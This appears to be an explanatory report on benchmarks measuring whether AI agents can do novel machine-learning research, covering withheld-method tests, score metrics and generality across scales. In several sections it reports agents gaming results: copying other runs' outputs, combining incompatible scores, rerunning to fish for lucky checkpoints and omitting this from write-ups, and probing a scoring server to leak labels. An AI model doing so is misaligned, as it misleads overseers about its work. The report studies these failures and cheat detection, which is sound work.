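When an agent fails to improve a well-tuned training script in an ordinary gym, there may have been no improvement left to find. A withheld-method test rules this out, because somebody has already achieved the gain. But the test requires that the model has not seen the paper describing the method, either in training or on the web. Newer models are trained on more recent data, so each task soon goes out of date.

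The comparison also puts the agent at a disadvantage, because a published method is a success picked from many research projects, most of which produced nothing as good, while the agent gets only a few attempts. A fair comparison would need several teams of human researchers starting from the same baseline, and they might recover none of the gain either.

### Five papers without their methods

*ResearchGym*, from February 2026, contains five such tasks. Its developers started with 1,387 papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. A language model narrowed these to 90 with public code, an objective metric and modest computing needs, and people chose the final five. The topics are:

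- cutting materials-science text into tokens
- matching images with captions when the queries differ from the training data
- explaining a network's predictions about time series
- teaching a network new classes without making it forget old ones, known as continual learning
- choosing which past experience a reinforcement-learning program should practise on, which it stores in a replay buffer

Each task has several sub-tasks, usually the same problem on different datasets, and one or more of them count as primary. There are 39 sub-tasks in total. The developers checked their work by putting each withheld method back, and got close to the published scores. Agents could search the web, but the search tool covered only pages from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses connected with the papers.

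An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model calls per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The developers then gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve.

The agent's one success was on time-series explanation, where it also beat the published method, which came from a paper ICML had highlighted. The agent's method explained the margin of the network's decision instead of only the predicted class's score, averaged the explanation over noisy copies of the input, and smoothed it over time. The developers consider this a new method that complements the withheld one.

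The agent beat both the baseline and the paper on the average of the main metric's two versions, but it led on only one of them. On that version it scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the paper. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the paper (0.602).

### Score ratios and recovered gains

*ResearchGym* compares tasks by dividing the agent's score by the published score, which is simpler than calculating the share of the known gain. This ratio can rank two agents in the wrong order. In the table, agent A has the GPT-5 agent's best accuracy on continual learning, and agent B is a hypothetical agent that improved somewhat on the replay-buffer baseline.

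| | Agent A, continual learning | Agent B, replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.75 | 3,395 |
| Published score | 88.01 | 4,102 |
| Agent's score | 80.42 | 3,600 |
| Score ratio | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gain over baseline | −6.33 | +205 |
| Share of the known gain | −502% | 29% |

Agent A made the starting solution considerably worse, while agent B recovered more than a quarter of the improvement reported in the paper, yet agent A scores higher on the ratio. All three measures rank agents in the same order on a single task. They can disagree when agents complete different tasks, as they often did here, or when someone averages over tasks.

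The ratio is misleading because it gives the agent credit for the baseline, so an agent that improves nothing can appear to have nearly succeeded. Submitting the continual-learning baseline unchanged would earn about 0.99. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, earned 0.985 on that task, slightly less than it would have earned by changing nothing.

The share has a different weakness: it becomes unstable when the published gain is small. On the first version of the time-series metric, the paper improved on the baseline by only 0.015, so the agent's share is 940%. In continual learning, the baseline's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, or 28% of the published gain, so luck alone can shift an agent's share substantially. Such a test works best with papers whose gains are much larger than the variation between random seeds.

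### Good ideas, badly carried out

The developers gave the agent a short description of each withheld method, without code or settings, to see whether it lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out. None of these runs beat the baseline on the primary sub-tasks. On the replay-buffer task, the agent described the method correctly in its plan, but the part of its program meant to generate new practice data never produced any. The final score was 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

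The developers conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than ideas. The hint did seem to help on the tokenization task, where the score rose from 49% of the published score in the best ordinary run to 83% with the hint. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was luck.

Many of the failures had little to do with machine learning. In one continual-learning run, a training job crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57 p.m. The agent checked the log at least six times that evening and noticed that the timestamp had not changed, but decided that the program was probably buffering its output. Another agent described its system as "in strong state" when its score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Agents also launched expensive runs before checking that the code worked, and changed several things at once, so they could not tell which change had helped. A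 tool for running experiments in parallel made the results worse. In one case, the agent cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes because it took empty logs as a sign of failure.

The ideas also varied less than their names did. In more than 20 runs on continual learning, every method combined a small set of trainable weights with a penalty for changing what had mattered for earlier classes. On the tokenization task, the agents always wrote rules for matching text, whereas the researchers who wrote the original paper had built a new dataset from thousands of documents they collected. *InnovatorBench*, which has its own, unrelated environment called ResearchGym, found similar impatience, poor use of resources and reliance on templates in agents built on models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.

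After each run, a separate inspection agent reads the logs, file changes and saved versions of the code for signs of cheating, such as an edited evaluator or suspiciously perfect scores. The developers tested this agent by planting known hacks and refined its prompts based on the results, though catching planted hacks is weaker evidence that it can catch other kinds.

Two cases from Claude Code show what an inspector has to look for. On the time-series task, the agent found folders from other agents' runs and copied their results into its own. The developers isolated the workspaces before the final runs. On the retrieval task, the agent reported success rates of 79.0% for finding captions from images and 79.26% for finding images from captions, as if one method had achieved both. The two scores came from different configurations, each of which scored only 0.1% in the other direction, and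 the developers threw the result out.

### Matching SDPO

*ResearchGym*'s models date from 2025. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of newer models, InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI. The withheld method was SDPO, the training technique in which a model that has seen feedback teaches a copy of itself that has not.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, designed SDPO to tell a model which part of an answer went wrong. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on the answer's reward. SDPO gives each token its own:

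$$A_t = \ln \frac{p(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token the model wrote, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $f$ is the feedback. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero. The model gave the faulty token a probability of 0.6 before seeing the error message, but would give it 0.1 with the message in its prompt. The advantage is $\ln(0.1/0.6) = -1.79$, so training discourages that token, while tokens unaffected by the feedback get an advantage near zero. On a set of programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO.

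Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

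Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the metrics. Sol left them out of its write-up.

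The write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms had very little effect. They also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where a model's reasoning showed that it had built on that work. Nothing in the write-ups was directly untrue, but a reader would have concluded that the models had invented something useful.

Before Epoch AI finished its study, newer models came out that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never named the method in its account, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and said its main novelty was a change that contributed little. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched SDPO's published result, so knowing the idea was not enough,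 as with the hints in *ResearchGym*.

InnovationEval so far has only one task, made from one paper, and the same measure gives very different results on another problem. In the version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, Prime Intellect started its agents at 3,290 steps and told them only that a better method existed. The best claimed record was 2,600 steps, so the known gain was 690. The table uses Prime Intellect's published results for the same two models.

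| Model | Share of SDPO's gain | Speedrun, after 24 hours | Speedrun, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 41% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 19% | 36% |

The best runs lasted several days, but Fable had already recovered far more of the gain after one day than it did in InnovationEval. Agents can make steady progress on the speedrun through many small improvements to the optimizer, such as limits on the size of weights and updates. SDPO's gain comes mainly from one idea, so an agent that misses it may have little to build on. The speedrun is also public and years old, so the models may have learned some of the winning techniques in training.

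### Choosing experiments when another agent writes the code

Poor execution makes it difficult to judge a model's research decisions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) therefore had each model design experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for all of them. Sherburn has kept the eight research problems unpublished so that models cannot learn them. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems with the same coding agent, and the best expert attempt on each problem was the standard for judging the models.

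The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the compute scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Their final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if progress on these problems slows towards the end of a run, because a slightly better researcher then reaches the expert's score much sooner. The results suggest that the best current models choose experiments very well when given a problem and reliable code. But a model can do this with familiar methods, so a high multiplier does not show that it invented anything.

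### Shallow and deep improvements

Another way to look for new methods is to read what agents changed. METR did this for the 77 nanoGPT speedrun records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. An analyst at METR, working with Claude Code, rated how deep each change was:

- **Shallow:** upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting.
- **Moderate:** adapting a technique in a way that takes expertise.
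- **Deep:** a new idea, or an old one applied somewhere unexpected.
- **Breakthrough:** a research contribution that others widely adopted, such as the Muon optimizer.

Shallow and moderate changes together made training 21 times faster, and deeper changes made it about 1.5 times faster again. METR also recorded where each idea came from. Ideas imported from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times.

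AI systems shared the credit for four of the records. All four changes were shallow or moderate, and none was an invention. One system, Station, found that the compiled code was ignoring a window-size setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR warns against concluding much from four records. Only a third of the later records contained an invention, so four picked at random would contain no inventions about 20% of the time.

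These totals also predate Brunborg's lookup table, which made training six times faster in a single step in October 2026. If METR classed the table as an invention, inventions would account for a larger speed-up than imported ideas.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction in a benchmark of ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to improve the algorithm, and can test its ideas on a substitute for the final metric that takes less compute. The researchers then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent has never used. A score of 0.1 means matching the repository's own algorithm, and 1.0 means the best value the metric can take.

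In August 2026, the average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These figures understate how well the agents did, because a score of 1.0 is often out of reach. On a task about removing weights from a language model, the best submissions cut the perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect guessing among) from 53.4 to 13.0 and scored 0.42. To score 1.0, a model would have to predict every token with certainty. A withheld-method test avoids this problem by measuring agents against a result that someone has achieved. The number of failures is easier to interpret. In 124 of the attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original algorithm, often by a tiny margin, or no usable model.

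A language model sorted 263 of the submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only the run's settings, such as its length or hyperparameters. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the loss or the update rule, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Si and colleagues had found the opposite for untested ideas, where the average algorithmic idea was worse than the baseline. The four hours of testing probably explain part of the difference. Stronger systems also changed the learning method more often, so the gap does not show how such a change would affect a weaker system's score. When one system's reasoning effort was raised from the lowest level to the highest, the share of its submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%.

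Some of the best solutions took a different approach to the problem, making clever use of existing techniques. In one task, the repository used reinforcement learning to train a model on a board puzzle. The agents with perfect scores instead generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. In the weight-removal task, the original method removes weights once and stops, but one agent added a round of training afterwards.

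Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026) is a broader comparison, named after recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems building better successors. Its four tasks are compressing text, training a small language model, improving an automated judge, and post-training a model for financial questions. On each task, 0 is the baseline, 0.5 is a chosen reference result and 1 is the theoretical best. In the October 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 averages 0.38 and Opus 5.5 averages 0.37.

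| Task | Reference | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Language-model training | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Automated judge | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Post-training | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models beat the reference only in language-model training, where the reference comes from a 2019 paper. Their programs trained for 30 minutes on one H100, while the paper's model took 175 hours on a much older chip. But the strongest submissions used techniques that people had published since then, so the task mainly tested how well the agents could choose and combine them. In post-training, only seven of the 27 models improved on the model they had started with. One of the seven, Fable 5.1, trained two new versions, rejected both and submitted the original weights with better instructions.

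Vals AI concludes that the strongest submissions mostly combined and tuned established techniques. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Whether a new combination is a new method

People also build most of their methods from existing parts. METR attributes a 20-fold speed-up in the speedrun to imported and adapted ideas. One change that METR rated as an invention, a way of giving the model information about pairs of tokens, combined a technique from 2017 with ideas from a recent DeepSeek project. SDPO combines two familiar methods, reinforcement learning and training one model on another's predictions. Hübotter and colleagues point out that a programmer can add it to existing reinforcement-learning code by replacing the advantages.

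Having old parts is therefore not a good reason to dismiss an agent's method. By that standard, SDPO would not count as new either, yet two of the strongest models of mid-2026 failed to find it. A better test is how likely a competent researcher would be to try the combination anyway. Adding a well-known attention routine to a slow training script is almost standard practice. Using a model's reaction to its own error messages to decide which tokens to discourage is much less obvious, even though each part was available.

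Experiments can provide some evidence. Suppose one change improves a score by 1 point and another by 2. If the two together improve it by 3, the agent has collected two useful techniques. If they improve it by 8, the agent has found an interaction that neither technique would have shown alone. This is a rough guide, since two changes can interact by accident, but it depends less on personal judgement than a label such as "shallow" or "deep".

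The share of a known gain that an agent recovers doesn't show whether it found a method that is new to it. Two agents that each recover half of a paper's gain get the same score, even if one used a standard penalty and the other used a mechanism nobody has used before. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, similarly say that benchmarks in general mainly measure correctness and overlook the diversity of methods. Someone who knows the literature well enough to recognize the method still has to read the code.

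A method can also be new to the agent without being new to the field. If Sol had worked out SDPO for itself, that would have been strong evidence of inventiveness, but it would not have given researchers a new method. Fable's CIFAR-10 record, by contrast, relied on a known technique but gave the field a faster method.

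## Whether gains hold for other models, data and scales

Claude Fable 5's CIFAR-10 speed-up probably helps on other data too, since ImageNet speedruns already used the same technique. A good gym score doesn't show that a change is likely to help on other data if nobody has tried it outside the gym.

The generality of a change is how widely it helps beyond the model, dataset and computing budget on which someone found it. A change that lowers the loss of every language model by 1% is far more useful than one that lowers it by 3% on a single small model trained for five minutes, but a gym built around that small model would score the second change higher. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes a search that scores ideas by running them, suggests that future searches could reward generality as well.

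### What short runs select for

Gyms use small models and short runs because a search needs many attempts. In eight hours, one machine can run 96 five-minute experiments or a single eight-hour one. The compute for a training run grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline from 2022, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model ten times as large therefore needs ten times as many tokens and about 100 times the compute.

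Short runs favour changes that pay off early. Suppose two methods have these losses after $t$ minutes of training:

$$L_A(t) = 3.10 + \frac{2}{t}, \qquad L_B(t) = 3.00 + \frac{4}{t}$$

| Minutes | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.50 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 3.40 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 60 | 3.13 | 3.07 |

A gym with a ten-minute limit would keep A and discard B, although B is better in any run longer than 20 minutes.

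At ten minutes, B's loss is falling twice as fast as A's, so in this example the slope would give a warning. Real curves are harder to read because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. This makes the loss drop sharply, so a run that has reached this phase looks better than one that has not. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the curves of different optimizers can cross several times during this phase. They recommend comparing only finished runs.

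An agent may not recheck its early decisions when the scale changes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about 100 experiments on an unusual image classifier design, moving to larger models and harder data as it went. Some choices from the small models carried over badly. The instruction to retune the training recipe for the new scale came from the researchers, who suggest building such rechecks into future systems.

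Many gains hold for other models and scales. Karpathy's autoresearch changes also sped up a model with twice as many layers, and the proposer that Lin and colleagues trained found gains on a model family absent from its training. In *AutoData* (2026), agents searched for better ways to select training data by testing them on a small GPT-2 model, and the resulting recipes also worked at several other model sizes.

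Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, gave a new search the discoveries agents had made in ten-minute runs, then trained the resulting model for an hour. It scored 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model of about the same size (lower is better). The new search could choose among the discoveries and modify them, so the result does not show that each one would improve an hour-long run on its own.

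### Claude agents and weak-to-strong supervision

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic tested agents' methods on other tasks and on a much larger model. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a capable model when the only teacher is a weaker one. AI safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

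Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by the weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 65% with the teacher's help has a PGR of 0.25.

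The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Together, the agents used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers therefore describe the test set as in effect a validation set, which makes results on other tasks more informative. They applied the agents' two best methods to judging maths answers and computer code, retuning only the hyperparameters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the results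 on code worse. It relied on the student model's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

The method had a similar problem in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then uses the strong model's own preferences to correct doubtful labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much, and the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its preferences, and suspect a better one would help.

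Anthropic's announcement says this was the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
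- On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked.
- Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- Some changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted and watched whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions prevented such hacks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours.

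Some of these shortcuts also passed a test on held-out questions from other sources, such as a harder maths competition, because the most common answer was usually correct for those too. Held-out data of the same kind can share the pattern that an agent exploited, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Optimizers that gain less on larger models

Human researchers have the same difficulty. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. One of these is Muon, which was developed in the nanoGPT speedrun on a 124-million-parameter model.

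Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives and found two reasons to doubt the claims. The first is that many papers had compared their optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely used recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. The researchers therefore tuned every optimizer separately, on models with 130 million to 520 million parameters and one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. They measured the speed-up as

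$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{tokens AdamW needs to reach a loss}}{\text{tokens the new optimizer needs to reach it}}$$

so an optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW needs 14 billion has a speed-up of 1.4. No alternative did better than that.

The second reason is that the advantage shrank as models grew. The best optimizers had a speed-up of up to 1.4 times at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the gain no longer carried over to other tests, with AdamW averaging 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon 66.98. Curves fitted to the results predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon was best up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but another optimizer, Soap, overtook it with more.

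Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They derived rules for how the learning rate and other settings should change with a model's size. Muon kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they used those rules, but its advantage quickly vanished when the rules were wrong.

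Wrong settings may not explain the whole disagreement. Wen, Hall and colleagues also adjusted their settings for model size, and a full search at 1.2 billion parameters confirmed their choices for AdamW. The two groups also used different amounts of data.

Speed-ups are hard to measure precisely because the loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% in loss, or 0.04 when the loss is 3. Kimi K2 shows that Muon works on a very large model, but it doesn't show how much slower a well-tuned AdamW would have been.

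A research gym that tests changes on larger models could easily make the same mistakes. If it keeps the small model's settings, it may reject a good change that only needed a different learning rate. If it retunes the new method but not the baseline, it will overstate the gain. A fair comparison requires retuning both at every size, which multiplies the compute needed.

### Past advances that depended on scale

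Some changes become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a compute multiplier $f(C)$. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$. When $f$ is the same for every $C$, an experiment on a small model is enough to measure it.

Most of the advances they tested were of that kind, and small. Better activation functions, normalization and similar changes mostly reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two each, and by less than a factor of ten altogether. By contrast, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating that trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

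The other advance that depended on scale was the Chinchilla rule itself, which replaced an earlier guideline that gave large models too little data. It contributed a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold, and these two advances account for most of it:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88$$

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. They also conflict with an earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which put the improvement over the same period at about 22,000-fold. That paper's main model left out changes in how quickly the loss falls with scale, because those changes seemed to have had little effect.

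If Gundlach and colleagues are right, an agent testing the two advances in a gym with small models would have recognized only the Transformer, whose 7.9-fold gain is hard to miss. The old and new guidelines for data gave nearly the same results on small models, so the agent would have had little reason to switch. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even worsen results on small models but improve them on large ones.

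Whether gains carry over to other models, data and scales also affects forecasts of how much automated research could speed up AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if agents suddenly found far better algorithms, the algorithms would make little difference until more compute was available.

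### Building generality into the score

The task generator DiscoGen tests an agent's algorithm on datasets the agent has never seen. For instance, an agent might design a loss function using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the evaluator would then use it to train a network on CIFAR-100. This is a stricter test than holding back some CIFAR-10 images, because the algorithm has to train a new network on a different problem.

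*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on DiscoBench, a fixed set of these tasks. Results were scored with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V3.2, trailed the standard algorithms by 98 points on the datasets it could use and by 146 on the hidden ones. A second agent also did worse against the standard algorithms on the hidden datasets, but the third did better, so the evidence of overfitting is modest. Some algorithms failed outright because the agent had written the array sizes of the visible datasets into the code.

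Goldie and colleagues also had a language model revise an agent's prompt 30 times, based on the agent's results. When each revision used a different task, the agent's rating on hidden datasets was 1067, compared with 965 when all 30 used the same one. A prompt tuned on five tasks had the highest rating on the visible datasets, 1063, so anyone who looked only at those would have picked it, even though its rating on the hidden datasets was only 978.

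This kind of test adds little compute if it is run only at the end. If an agent runs 50 experiments on each of two datasets, then one on each of two hidden datasets, the test adds 2% more runs. It adds more compute if the hidden datasets are slow to run, as they tend to be in DiscoBench. In reinforcement learning, every attempt that earned a reward would also need runs on the hidden datasets.

*Several settings and model sizes.* Each of the 140 tasks in Lyu, Yang and colleagues' *MLS-Bench* (2026) scores a method in at least three settings, which can be different datasets, environments or model sizes. A score of 0.5 means matching the best human method in the comparison. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores for the settings:

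$$S = (S_1 S_2 S_3)^{1/3}$$

A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 has an ordinary average of 0.55, which would rank it above a method that scores 0.5 everywhere. Its geometric mean is only 0.32, so ranking by geometric mean puts the more general method first.

Running the whole benchmark takes 704.7 hours on an H100 GPU, or about five hours per task. To reduce computing time, Lyu and colleagues shrink some experiments, but only if the known methods still rank in their published order. This check is sensible, but it cannot guarantee that a new method will keep its rank on a larger model. The leading models of early 2026 were far from reliably beating the human methods, and were better at tuning than at inventing.

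Testing on much larger models takes far more compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, training four models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters takes about 107 times the compute of training the smallest alone, and the largest accounts for almost 80% of the total. A gym could use less compute by testing a change on the larger models only if it succeeds on the smallest, but it would then miss any method that helps only at scale.

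*A fitted scaling curve.* A gym could also run a method at several small sizes, fit a curve and reward the gain it predicts for a large model. This avoids the most expensive run, but the prediction can be very sensitive to measurement error. Suppose a method has a speed-up of 1.4 at 130 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. A straight line through these points on logarithmic scales reaches 1, meaning no speed-up, at about 3 billion parameters. If the second speed-up were 1.2 instead, the line would reach 1 at about 17 billion. By Qiu and colleagues' rule, the difference between 1.1 and 1.2 corresponds to only a 0.4% difference in loss.

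Agents are also poor at choosing the experiments for such a curve. *SLDBench v2* (2026) measured how well eight agent systems predicted the results of large experiments from smaller ones, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. When the agents received all the smaller results at the start, each system's median $R^2$ was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose experiments and pay for each one, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. They favoured cheap experiments, spending 8% to 44% of what the full set would have cost, and often missed the conditions they needed to predict larger runs. The designers of a gym that rewards a predicted gain should therefore choose the model sizes themselves.

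## Whether a higher score amounts to a research contribution

If an agent's change to a training script passes an audit and still helps with fresh seeds, larger models and other data, few people would dispute that the new method is better. They could still disagree about whether the agent has contributed to research, because that depends on what they want research to produce.

### The argument for counting it

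The argument for counting such a gain has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Much AI research aims at measurable ends, such as a lower loss for the same amount of compute.
2. An evaluator can measure progress towards those ends.
3. Therefore a verified, general gain is a contribution, wherever it came from and whether or not anyone can explain it.

The first premise is true of a large part of the field. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from two advances that showed up as better scores. But some good questions have no natural metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. One was whether a language model's "persona" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled through its weights, which can't be settled with a single number. The other called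 for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. An evaluator can score a detector, but the method also had to depend on something specific to that kind of model, which the agent had to identify.

The second premise is truer of the metric than of the goal behind it. A gym measures the loss of a small model, while most people want a lower loss for a large one. The metric also leaves out the work a change creates for other people. A change might cut training time by 2% but add 500 lines of code that break whenever someone upgrades a library. A gym could subtract points for each added line, but someone would have to decide how many lines a 1% cut in training time justifies.

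It seems right that the origin of a gain shouldn't matter. A training run finishes just as early whether the speedup came from a professor, a search program or an accident. But a gain has to be new to the field to count as research, so installing a published optimizer in a company's training script doesn't qualify, though it may be very valuable to the company.

Researchers don't usually insist on an explanation of why a method works. Batch normalization, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network during training, spread quickly after 2015. In 2018 another group found that the inventors' explanation had little to do with why it worked, and people kept using the method.

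The argument also depends on the unstated premise that progress toward one of a field's goals is enough to count as a contribution to it. That is reasonable for a field as practical as machine learning. With that premise and the novelty condition, the argument succeeds, but it shows only that a gain of this kind is one sort of contribution. There may be others that scores don't measure, and an agent that is good at producing gains may be bad at the rest of research.

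### What the score leaves out

An explanation is useful mainly because it predicts where a method will work. Suppose a change lowers the loss because it stops certain numbers in the attention mechanism from growing too large. Anyone who knows this can check whether those numbers grow in another model and guess whether the change will help before training with it. Without the explanation, they have to test the change on every model they care about. A gym gives an agent the same reward whether or not it finds the explanation.

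A gym's question and measure are also fixed in advance, so it cannot reward an agent for inventing them. For example, an agent can earn a reward for entering the nanoGPT speedrun, which turned Karpathy's training code into a contest with a target and a set of rules. It could not have earned one for creating the contest, because doing so did not itself lower the loss, even though the contest produced the Muon optimizer and dozens of smaller improvements.

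A search by experiment score would also discard informative negative results, such as the failed method reported in The AI Scientist's best-known paper.

### Three hard cases

An unexplained 2% speed-up saves $2 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and 35 such changes would halve the training time if their effects multiplied. They might not, because two changes can fix the same underlying problem, and without explanations researchers have to try the changes together to find out which ones overlap. Even a single 2% speed-up is still a contribution by any practical standard, though a small one, and a gym is well suited to finding it.

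A paper that changes what other people try without improving a metric is harder to score. Wen, Hall and colleagues' comparison of optimizers is close to being such a paper. A gym might have given them some reward for retuning AdamW, but none for their main finding, that the advantage of newer optimizers shrinks as models grow. Yet someone who had read the paper would tune the baseline before claiming a speed-up and would be wary of results from very small models. This kind of influence takes months or years to appear, whereas a reward has to arrive soon after the episode ends.

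The last case is a correct ablation showing that removing a celebrated component changes nothing. The gain in score is zero, or slightly positive if the component was slowing training down. The result could still be very valuable to the field, because other researchers can stop using the component and stop trying to explain why it works.

The ablation has to be precise enough to support that conclusion. Jordan measured seed noise of 0.15 percentage points on CIFAR-10. With that much noise, eight runs with the component and eight without give a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 points. If the component's inventors had reported a gain of 0.5 points, finding no difference would contradict them. Ruling out a reported gain of 0.1 points would take about 18 runs of each version.

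AI agents often misinterpret null results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents wrote research papers over twelve weeks. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect.

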